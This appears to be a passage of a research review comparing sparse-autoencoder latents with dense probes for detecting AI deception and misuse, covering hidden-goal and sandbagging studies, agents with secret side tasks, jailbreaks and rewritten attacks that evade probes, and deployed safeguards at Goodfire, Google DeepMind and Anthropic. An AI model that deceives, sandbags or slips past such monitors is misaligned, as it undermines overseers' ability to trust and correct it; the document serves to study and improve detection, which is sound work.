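The difference may come from what makes an example deceptive. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive versions have the same question and answer and differ only in the background given in the system prompt, as in the training data. In the role-play set, the scenario and question stay the same and the answer changes. A probe that had learned to recognise deceptive background information would do well on AI Liar, but this would not help it on the role-play set. Both sets are out-of-distribution in the usual sense, so a study that used only AI Liar would have made the probes look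 very robust.

Apollo's dense probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on the same role-play set, and Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the gap is due to Apollo's much larger model. Tests on other small models are consistent with this. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a forum post, applies Apollo's method to five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset but 0.468 over 30 tests on other datasets. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. Choosing the probe's directions by their verbal descriptions improved the two lower scores.

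Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Kumar's experiments, the largest model was the most vulnerable to changes in style, and the probe trained on role-play transferred worse on the 27-billion-parameter model than on the 4-billion-parameter one.

### The prompt used to build the probe

Natarajan and colleagues studied which choices make one deception probe better than another. They trained 2,000 dense probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of system prompts, the set of true statements, the tokens the probe read and the layer. They calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

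| Choice | Share of variation, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variation, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| True statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the options the team tried. On Gemma, for example, it compared only three layers, and including some very early ones would probably have made the choice of layer matter more. But the prompts' share is very large and is similar in two very different models, so prompt wording clearly matters a lot.

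The team then looked for a pair of prompts that would work for every kind of deception. It wrote 57 new pairs, 23 of them based on a list of specific behaviours such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, along with some harmless controls. Apollo's original prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best behaviour-specific pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

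The last figure is inflated because the team used the test results to choose the prompts, but some of the gains look too large to be due to chance. On one part of MASK, prompts about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. In further tests on synthetic data, probes matched to a known type of deception often outperformed the original probe.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them and build a probe for each. That is sensible for known threats, but following this advice would largely mean giving up on detecting unanticipated kinds of deception, which was the main reason to want better generalization. Latents would have an important advantage if they could detect these. However, a comparison that uses only one pair of prompts can't show whether they can, because using another pair could change the dense probe's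 score by more than the typical gap between dense and SAE probes.

### When truth and output always agree

A probe can classify its training data perfectly without anyone being able to tell what it detects. Jayabahu demonstrates this with a simple game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret, either 0 or 1, and the model must tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret | Correct move in the game |
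|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | Answer 0 |
| Ally | 1 | Answer 1 |
| Rival | 0 | Answer 1 |
| Rival | 1 | Answer 0 |

Suppose researchers train a probe to read the secret, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the secret and the answer are always the same. A probe that reads the secret and a probe that reads the upcoming answer would fit the labels equally well, and adding more such conversations would never distinguish them. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

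The two possibilities imply opposite results for rivals. If the probe detects the answer, it will rank the secrets in reverse. In general, if its AUROC for the answer is a, its AUROC for the secret is 1 − a, because every pair of examples ranked correctly for one label is ranked incorrectly for the other.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret when tested on rivals. The same activations still contained the secret, since a probe trained on both allies and rivals detected it with an AUROC of 1.000. Because the model always lied to rivals, the first probe's average AUROC for the model's answer must have been 0.994.

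A good validation score doesn't help choose between the two readings. In another experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes had perfect accuracy on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, their AUROCs for the secret were 0.080 and 0.986.

The game is much simpler than real deception. The prompt states the secret, so the successful probe may have detected a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. The successful probe also had about twice as many training examples as the other probe, including labelled lies, which developers may not have for the kind of deception they want to detect.

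A similar ambiguity appears in ordinary datasets. In Kumar's instructed lies, the model may have answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, despite being told to lie. The probe for the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.998 on examples with a confirmed lie and 0.999 on the rest, so it evidently didn't need a lie to be present. It may have detected an intention to deceive, or just a prompt that asked for deception. The two always occur together, so the labels can't be used to tell which one it detected.

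Aliasing might also explain some of the AUROCs far below 0.5 in other studies, such as the 0.147 in Kumar's transfer tests, but Jayabahu doesn't claim that it does. Reversing the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.147 into 0.853, but an operator without labelled examples of the new deception wouldn't know to reverse them.

Using latents doesn't remove the ambiguity. If a dictionary had one latent for the secret and one for the answer, both would separate the conversations with allies perfectly, so a selection rule based on labels couldn't distinguish between them. A person could choose between them by their descriptions, as Marks hoped, but the inactive deception latents in *The Secret Agenda* show that descriptions can be badly misleading.

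### Training on many kinds of falsehood

Most of these failures involve probes trained on a single, narrow kind of deception. To train probes on a wider range, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI built FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half of the conversations contain a knowing falsehood. The falsehood nearly always contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation, so the label doesn't depend on guessing what a particular model believes.

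Researchers tested the probes on AI agents that had a main task and secret instructions to do something else as well. After each step, they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They ran the probe once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No", and used the difference between the two scores. This cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

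The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two sets of agent tasks. The strongest competing monitors, language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning, had 0.977 and 0.976. The team left out some commercial models because they refused too many requests. It also used a more specific question for BashArena, asking directly about a hidden side task, because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long runs. A developer who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect may not be able to choose the question as well.

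The probes also detected lies that no one could identify from the text. Two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, but one of them did have it. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on familiar data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes performed better on SHADE-Arena as the team added training data. Moustafa and colleagues, by contrast, found that a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set for any of their tests. The two results may be compatible, since Moustafa's team used only 1,000 examples, while Hollinsworth's team used far more data from more varied sources and, in most cases, more complex probes.

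FIBS raises the standard that latents have to meet, because much of the poor transfer in earlier studies may disappear when a supervised probe has enough varied data. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not train probes on latents, so their results don't show whether latents would also have benefited from more varied data.

### From staged to unprompted deception

Direct comparisons between latents and dense probes have tested little deceptive behaviour. In Apollo's study, the dense probes scored close to the maximum, and in the study by Moustafa and colleagues, most scores were close to chance or below it. Both studies used deception that researchers had set up, so neither shows which detector would do better on deception that arises on its own.

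Kumar warns that existing benchmarks mainly use system prompts to make models deceive, and that nobody knows whether the results carry over to a model that deceives for its own strategic reasons. The training examples may also be unrealistic because researchers often insert a lie that the model didn't write. Anthropic says detectors might learn the wrong features from such examples.

In the post *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie and used the models' written reasoning to check that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better with more capable models when a prompt had asked for the lie. But every detector based on activations or on the probabilities of the model's answers did much worse on lies that came from training, so results on prompted lies were a poor guide to results on trained ones.

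Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes were highly effective in the hidden-goal setting where probes from Cooney's team had failed. Better training data and stronger probes may therefore close part of the gap. But researchers trained the hidden goals into these models, and a model that learned to deceive on its own might represent its deception differently.

*AgentDecept* comes closer to testing deception that nobody requested. Zhang and colleagues gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps and put them under pressure, for example with broken files or conflicting orders from an apparent authority. An honest answer was always possible. Among the runs on which an AI judge reached a verdict, it found misleading reports in about 25% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro and none of those by Claude Opus 5.

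The team trained dense probes to detect explicit false claims and tested them on real runs by Gemini, with 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. The AUROC was 0.979, but the share of deceptive runs that the probe caught depended heavily on the threshold:

| False positive rate, per ordinary turn | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

An operator who can tolerate false alarms on 5% of turns would catch all 37 deceptive runs in this test. At a limit of 1%, the operator would catch only seven, or about 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 34%. These false positive rates count turns rather than whole runs, which averaged 16 turns. Where real deception is rare, even a 1% rate could produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

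Gemini wrote the misleading report, but Zhang and colleagues fed its transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and ran the probe on that model's activations. The result therefore shows how well a probe can detect deception from another model's reading of the transcript. It doesn't test whether Gemini's own activations would have distinguished a lie from an honest mistake.

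## Using interpretability to clean data and choose what a probe may use

Interpretability can also improve a supervised probe instead of replacing it. A developer can check which latents separate harmful from harmless training examples. If one of them is unrelated to harm, the developer can correct the data or stop the probe from using that pattern. The resulting detector can still be an ordinary dense probe.

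### Flaws that latents revealed in training data

Smith and colleagues found the question-mark latent by looking at the latents whose average activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. They then checked the data and found that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They also used latents to find smaller differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and gave both sets the same format before training the final probes.

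The team isn't sure it would have noticed the problem with dense probes alone, unless someone had read through the data. It also points out that the SAE doesn't have to be trained on the model the probe will monitor, because the flaw is in the data. Researchers with no SAE for their own model can run their prompts through Gemma 2 and look at its SAE latents.

Bricken and colleagues noticed that their bioweapons classifier put a large weight towards "harmless" on a latent that responded to instructions about academic formatting. The latent was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three of their synthetic datasets, mostly harmless ones. This showed that harmful prompts with this sort of formatting could get past both the classifier on latents and the dense probe. Cues that the team found by inspecting single entries of the raw activations had much less effect.

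However, removing the latent and retraining the classifier did not improve it. Performance stayed about the same on the human-written prompts and fell on several synthetic test sets, including the translated one, probably because those sets shared the flaw and the cue still predicted the right answer. An operator who judged the repair by the synthetic scores would have put the cue back. The cue probably also contributed to the high scores on translated prompts, because translating a prompt doesn't remove its formatting instructions.

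Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws among their 113 tasks. In one task, a single latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUROC of 0.82. It responded mainly to full stops, and the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The team had to look at where the latent was active to find this, because its description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", didn't mention punctuation. Another latent, supposedly for mathematical or programming notation, separated three sets of news stories by topic with an AUROC of about 0.99. The team thinks it was tracking the length of the text, since it also separated short texts from long ones perfectly. At least a few of the 113 tasks therefore don't require a probe to recognise the concept they are named after.

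### A latent that disagreed with the labels

Latents can reveal wrong labels as well as spurious cues. One of the 113 tasks uses CoLA, an established dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, although its AUROC on the task was only 0.76. They looked at the sentences labelled grammatical on which the latent was most active. Most were plainly ungrammatical, such as "He will can go".

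To estimate how many labels were wrong, the team had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences. The majority verdict differed from the label in 25% of cases. In an earlier check by the dataset's creators, native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels, so the language models may have been wrong in some of these cases.

The team then trained three classifiers on the original labels: a dense probe, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and a classifier that used only the grammar latent. Measured against the majority verdict, all three were about as accurate on new sentences as the original labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single-latent classifier was the most accurate, the SAE probe came second and the dense probe was well behind.

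This doesn't make the latent a better detector of bad grammar. Its overall accuracy was no higher, so it must have made more mistakes on the correctly labelled sentences. For example, a classifier that gets half of the mislabelled sentences and 83% of the rest right has about the same overall accuracy, 75%, as one that gets only a fifth of the mislabelled sentences but 93% of the rest right. The latent is useful for finding bad labels because its mistakes differ from those in the labels. A classifier with one latent has little more than a threshold to fit, so it can't learn the labellers' habits as a dense probe can.

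That may also explain why SAE probes gave no average advantage when the same team flipped labels at random. Random errors, unlike many real labelling errors, contain no pattern for a dense probe to learn.

### Finding the same flaws with a dense probe

Kantamneni and colleagues then looked for the same flaws without an SAE. They took the sentences labeled "grammatical" that a dense probe most confidently called ungrammatical, and found that most of these were also mislabeled. One sentence, "An example of these substances be tobacco", was among the top five for both the probe and the latent. For the ChatGPT task, they ran the dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation, which points to the same flaw they had found with the latent. Smith and colleagues expect that this method would have worked on their data too.

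So an SAE isn't necessary for either kind of cleaning, but it has some advantages, including convenience. Public websites already have descriptions and examples for many latents, while a developer with a new dense probe has to collect examples for it.

An SAE probe also splits the evidence into parts, whereas a dense probe produces one score that mixes every cue it has learned. If harmless prompts differ from harmful ones in both question marks and closing brackets, the dense probe's highest-scoring texts may all be questions, and the developer won't notice the brackets until they have fixed the imbalance in questions and trained another probe. A list of SAE latents can show both at once. Kantamneni and colleagues call this a theoretical advantage but did not test whether it saves time or finds flaws that a dense probe would miss.

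### Removing spurious features from a classifier

Cleaning the data is impossible if every available example has the flaw. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) proposed SHIFT, a method that instead lets a person change the classifier by removing the features it shouldn't depend on.

The demonstration used short biographies of professors and nurses. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could fit the labels by learning either gender or profession. This is the same perfect aliasing as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the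 time.

The researchers estimated how much each latent contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training set and selected the 67 that contributed most. They read the passages on which each latent was most active and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, for example because the latent promoted words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero inside the model. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same flawed data with those latents still set to zero.

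After this, the classifier's answers matched gender about half the time, as they should. The person who chose the latents had no gender labels and no examples of male nurses or female professors. The researchers also tried choosing 55 latents automatically, using labels from the balanced data. This gave the same average accuracy as human judgement but lower accuracy for the worst of the four groups (62.9% against 76.0%).

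However, gender is an easy cue to remove. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a forum post, repeated the experiment with simpler methods. One removed only the ten latents immediately after the embedding layer, which represents individual words before the model combines them. Another deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a new probe without an SAE.

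| How the classifier was made | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed data, no correction | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Only the 10 word-level latents removed | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 latents removed | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted from the training text | 93.7% | 89.2% |
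| Balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Deleting words did as well as the full method. The comparison slightly favors deletion, because its 93.7% comes from a probe on layer 1. On layer 4, which the original experiment used, deletion reached 86.5%. The result still suggests that the SAE did little more than find gendered words.

A commenter on the post accepted the main criticism and worried that SHIFT may have worked only because it amounted to word deletion, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. The commenter thought the existing evidence against this was very weak. They also noted that SHIFT has one advantage over word deletion. Reading latents can expose a cue that nobody had noticed, whereas a developer has to know about a cue before deleting the words that carry it.

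### Later versions of the method

Switching off a latent may not remove the cue, because other features can carry the same information. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, give the example of a job-recommendation system that ignores an applicant's gender but can still infer it from the name Alice. Because people can't review tens of thousands of latents, their method has a language model look at the text that most activates each one and decide, using human-written guidelines, whether a classifier for the task may use it. A classifier for diagnosing disease, for example, would not be allowed to use the hospital or the date of the appointment.

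The method subtracts the rejected latents from each activation,

x⁺ = x − Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, summed over the rejected latents i

and trains a classifier on x⁺. A penalty discourages the classifier's weights from pointing in the same directions as the rejected latents, which is meant to deal with cues like the name. Wu and colleagues report better generalization in their tests, which cover toxic chat, diagnosis and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The classifier still reads everything that is left of the activation, including the part the SAE could not reconstruct. It is a dense probe with certain directions discouraged, and so avoids much of the information loss that hurt SAE probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

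Other researchers turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for SAEs, called spurious correlation removal. The benchmark trains a probe on labels for the spurious attribute and uses it to pick the latents to remove (*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). *Aligned Training* (2026) uses this benchmark to compare ways of training SAEs, and its method consistently beats a standard SAE on Pythia-160M. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies a similar rule to images, removing latents that are more active, on average, when the spurious attribute is present.

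These procedures score how cleanly an SAE separates two known concepts, but they don't test whether anyone could recognise an unknown cue from its latents, which is the part of SHIFT that matters most here. They need examples labelled for the spurious attribute, and a developer who has those already knows what is wrong with the data.

Choosing latents by formula can also make a bias worse. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, removed latents from Gemma 2 9B to reduce its demographic stereotypes while keeping its ability to recognise demographic groups. Choosing latents by their estimated effect on the model's answers worked for stereotypes about race, gender and professions. For stereotypes about education, it increased the overall bias, and choosing by correlation worked better.

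### Choosing directions for a deception probe

The forum post on SHIFT proposed the harder test of using the method to build a better deception probe with the data from Apollo's study. Yoo and Skapars did something close to this, but with principal components instead of SAE latents. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction in which they vary most, and each later component captures the most remaining variation. Principal components need no labels, like SAE latents, but there are few of them and they aren't designed to match concepts.

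The training data were role-play conversations, 59 honest and 172 deceptive. With only 231 examples, a dense probe on Llama 3.1 8B is free to rely on almost anything that distinguishes the two groups. Yoo and Skapars computed the top 100 components of the role-play activations and confined the probe to a subset S of them:

score = σ(b + Σ wⱼ (vⱼ · x)), summed over the components j in S

Here vⱼ is the direction of component j and x is the activation averaged over the model's response, after rescaling. The probe is still linear in the activation, but its weights can only be a combination of the chosen directions.

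They first checked whether a probe using only some subset of components would transfer. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the test domain, and stopped when no addition raised it by more than 0.001. They always trained the probe's weights on the role-play data. With 8 to 15 components, these probes performed nearly as well as probes trained on the test domain. The role-play data were therefore good enough to train a transferable probe, provided the right components were chosen.

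An operator can't run that search without labelled examples of the new deception. The role-play probe's weights didn't help to choose components either. When restricted to the components it weighted most heavily, the probe performed about as poorly as the unrestricted probe, which suggests that it relied mostly on patterns specific to role-play.

Yoo and Skapars then used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate the components. For each component, they gave it the eight role-play examples at either extreme. It described the contrast between them and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low ratings to surface cues and task-specific phrasing. It rated every component twice and never gave a rating above 6. The 19 components that got a 6 both times formed the subset S.

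| Components available to the role-play probe | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| The 19 that the language model rated highest | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Those found with labels from the test domain | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The ratings closed 78% of the gap to label-guided selection for insider-trading reports and 25% for sandbagging. On a third test, where the trader has to confirm a lie it told earlier, the unrestricted probe already did well, and most ways of choosing components did about equally well.

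Using fewer components doesn't by itself explain the improvement. The 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both tests in the table than those the language model chose, and so did the 81 it passed over. A comparison with many random sets of 19 would also have been useful, since the components with the most variance may contain unusually many surface cues.

The ratings were far from perfect. One top-rated component contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, which is a plausible sign of deception in many settings. But the language model gave only a 3 to a component that contrasts talk of medical leave with project updates, and the label-guided search had picked that component for both tests in the table. Of the five components that the search picked for more than one test, three had the top rating, compared with about one expected by chance.

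The insider-trading result is stronger than the sandbagging result. Its AUROC of 0.881 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.06 because only 61 of the examples are deceptive, but the gain of 0.175 is much larger than that. On sandbagging, the gain of 0.056 is only slightly larger than the margin of about ±0.04, though testing both probes on the same examples makes such a difference somewhat easier to establish.

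Both results come from one layer of one 8-billion-parameter model and one small training set. Yoo and Skapars also did not intervene on the components to check that they carry the contrasts in their descriptions. A direction that captures denial will respond to honest denials too, a caveat included in GPT-5-mini's output, so the probe might raise many false alarms on ordinary conversations.

### A judgement about what should transfer

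In the experiments with the largest gains, a person or a language model decided which patterns should still hold after the shift, and the plain dense probe was not given that information. The original argument was that a sparse probe on latents would favour the true signal automatically. In the earlier example with a concept s and a spurious cue q, sparse and dense probes both reach an AUROC of 1.0 once someone identifies and removes q.

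This makes the SAE less important than the original claim suggested. Yoo and Skapars got their improvement without one, and deleting gendered words worked as well as removing latents. The method still needs a way to divide the activation into parts that someone can read and judge. Latents may be better parts than principal components, but nobody has compared the two on the same deception data.

The judge also needs good options to choose from. When Kantamneni's team had a language model prune SAE latents, they saw little gain, but the model was choosing among only eight latents, already selected using the training labels. GPT-5-mini could choose among 100 components, regardless of how well they separated the role-play examples. If the patterns that best fit the training data often fail to transfer, a shortlist based on training labels will leave out many of the options the judge should pick.

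A developer who can say which patterns shouldn't matter can also write training examples that break them, as Kumar did with extra styles of speech. This is simpler than rating directions, and it works with any classifier. Choosing directions is better when such examples are hard to produce, as with a model that deceives for its own reasons. But it can't add a signal that the training data lack, and the gain on sandbagging may be small partly because a language model can infer little about deliberate underperformance from role-play conversations.

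## Detectors in deployed systems

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers chose the distribution shift themselves. Once a detector is deployed, its users create the shift, and the developer can't know in advance what it will be. Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each described detectors they built for live services. Goodfire's detector uses SAE latents, while the other two use probes on raw activations.

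### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' messages to its AI agent before processing the messages further. Training on customers' real data would have defeated the purpose, so the detector had to learn from synthetic messages and then work on real ones. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the detector, which the two companies call the first known use of SAEs in a company's guardrails.

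The detector runs Llama 3.1 8B alongside the agent's own model, only to get Llama's activations. At each token, an SAE converts the layer 12 activation into latents. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) then assigns the token to one of four kinds of personal data or to none. Goodfire trained the SAE on English and Japanese web text and gave it 32,768 latents, eight times the number of entries in the activation.

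Goodfire compared the detectors mainly by recall, the share of personal data they caught:

| Baseline | What it reads | Recall on real messages, compared with the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees or a random forest | Raw activations | Clearly lower |
| Attention probe | Raw activations | Lower, but closer |
| Attention probe | Latents | Lower |
| DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task | Text | Equal for exact matches, higher for partial ones |

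Goodfire plots the recall figures without stating them, so the exact size of the lead can't be confirmed.

This is better evidence for latents than most of the earlier positive results. The distribution shift is real, and latents still outperformed raw activations when both detectors used a random forest. Pooling can't explain the lead either, because the detector classifies each token separately.

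The baselines leave some doubt about the comparison. Decision trees suit latents better than raw activations, as Anthropic's team found with its bioweapons classifiers. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and reports that boosted trees worked best on raw activations, but it doesn't say which data it compared them on. If it used the synthetic data, it may have passed over a simpler probe that would have transferred better. The attention probe on latents did worse than the random forest on latents, so the choice of classifier mattered as well as the choice of input.

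DeBERTa, a supervised detector with no interpretable parts, matched or beat the SAE probe despite using a much smaller model. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is better in some settings but argues that a company already running Llama for one check can add probes for others at almost no cost.

Goodfire was surprised that latents won and suggests several possible reasons. The shift may be larger than those in earlier studies, the dictionary is relatively small, the task is to classify tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the data is in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. On data like the training set, SAE probes did better in Japanese and in mixed text but not in English alone. But these tests used different SAEs, and the Japanese one also used a different version of Llama, so they don't isolate the effect of language. Japanese text in the SAE's training data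 may also have helped, as extra biology text helped Anthropic's classifier.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Rakuten's data is private, so nobody outside the two companies can repeat the test on it. Goodfire's customer story about the project puts the saving over language models used as judges at 15 to 500 times, while the research post puts it at 10 to 500 times. Dense probes offer the same saving, so it is no reason to prefer latents. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with Goodfire staff, list personal data among the tasks where latents sometimes do worse than raw activations, but it is unclear whether this refers to Rakuten.

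### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data included attack requests labelled by security experts, synthetic conversations that become malicious over several turns, and harmless prompts, some from real users.

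Every test set differed from the training data. The ordinary harmless prompts, for example, came from a different Google product and were all about coding. The largest difference was length. The team trained only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. It also tested the probes on prompts padded with computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

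The team set each probe's threshold on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. These are some of the error rates on the test sets:

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary coding prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 63.3% | 1.05% |
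| Attention probe | 87.9% | 2.4% | 35.9% | 0.3% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 3.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% |
| The team's selected probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 8.7% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because a few harmful tokens barely change the average. Suppose 50 harmful tokens each score 10 and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −1, the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe computes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. If ten harmful tokens appear in a row, the highest average is 10 regardless of the prompt's length.

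Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, which give the detector more chances to raise one. If each run of ten tokens had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the detector, a harmless prompt with 900,000 runs would set it off 59% of the time. One of the maximum-based probes flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, while the selected probe flagged 1.2%.

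In the earlier comparisons between latents and dense probes, attention pooling removed most of the SAE probes' apparent advantage on familiar data. Here, however, an attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of the long attacks. If the team had compared it with an SAE probe that takes each latent's maximum, the latents might have seemed to generalize far better for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Researchers therefore need to choose the dense probe's pooling based on the expected shift as well as performance on familiar data.

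Kramár and colleagues did not include an SAE probe in their comparison. Several of them had worked on the earlier negative studies of SAE probes, so the omission probably reflects those results and adds no new evidence. The study does show how much supervised probes can improve without SAE latents. Weighted error over all the test sets fell from 6.18% for the averaging probe to 2.64% for the selected one, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team tried 100 random starting points for each design and found that changing the design helped far more than picking the best starting point.

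Some distribution shifts remained difficult. The selected probe missed 42% of a set of attacks rewritten by a language model, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Combining the two detectors gave the lowest error, with the probe handling clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to the larger model. The error bars are wide, so the exact ranking of the best methods is uncertain.

Google DeepMind says this work informed the probes it now uses in Gemini, but the published error rates come from the test sets, not the deployed system. Some of the harmless test prompts were real traffic, while the attacks came from experts and language models rather than from people trying to misuse the service. The false positive rates are therefore more realistic than the rates of missed attacks.

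### Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic protects some of its models with separate classifiers that check users' prompts and the models' answers, particularly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company trained the original versions on synthetic data, so they faced the same kind of shift as Rakuten's detector.

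Running a second large model on every exchange takes a lot of compute. In 2025, Anthropic tested detectors that need less because they reuse the main model's activations. Linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, with almost no extra compute. The researchers said they still needed to test the probes against attackers who adapt to them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything, it can have a fairly high false positive rate without annoying many users. Anthropic also trained linear probes and found that they worked best when combined with the separate classifiers.

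Two published versions of the abstract give different figures:

| | Version in the conference proceedings | Version on the conference website |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in computing cost | 40 times | 5.4 times |
| Share of production traffic refused | 0.05% | 0.036% |
| Testing by people trying to defeat the system | More than 1,700 hours | More than 560,000 queries |
| Role of the probes | Part of the production system | A separate experiment |

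The savings probably describe different systems, since the paper attributes the factor of 5.4 to the two-stage design before it introduces the probes. It is unclear which refusal rate applies to the system now in use. The United Nations University's summary, *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, adds that the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, but neither abstract includes that figure.

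At a refusal rate of 0.05%, at most 500 in a million exchanges are false alarms, a far stricter limit than most of the experiments on latents used. The evidence on missed attacks is harder to interpret. In both versions, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give, but an attack that succeeded on seven would not have counted.

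In Anthropic's 2024 experiment, latents did better on translated prompts, yet the probes Anthropic describes for its safeguards use raw activations. Latents may have done worse in later tests, or they may have required too much computation. A linear probe on an activation with 4,096 entries needs 4,096 multiplications per token. An SAE encoder the size of Goodfire's needs about 134 million, roughly 1.7% of the work an 8-billion-parameter model does per token. With a million latents, the encoder would need about half as much work as the model. A probe on a few latents can skip the others, unless the SAE keeps only the most active latents, as Goodfire's does, and so has to compute them all. So a company may reasonably choose a probe on raw activations even if latents generalize slightly better.

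### Latents in system cards

Developers also monitor their own models before release, and report some of the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives a detailed account of latents used in this way. The concepts of interest included deception, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The procedure had four steps:

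1. Use an automated system to write contrasting texts for each concept, and identify the matching latents.
2. Sample transcripts from the model's training, and record each latent's highest activity in each transcript.
3. Flag transcripts where that activity is in the top 1% relative to a reference set.
4. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts and discard irrelevant groups, then have people review the most worrying ones.

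The fourth step is necessary partly because some latents were active when the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. Monitoring many latents can also produce many false flags. If a developer monitored 50 unrelated latents, each with a 1% chance of flagging a harmless transcript, about 39% of harmless transcripts would get at least one flag.

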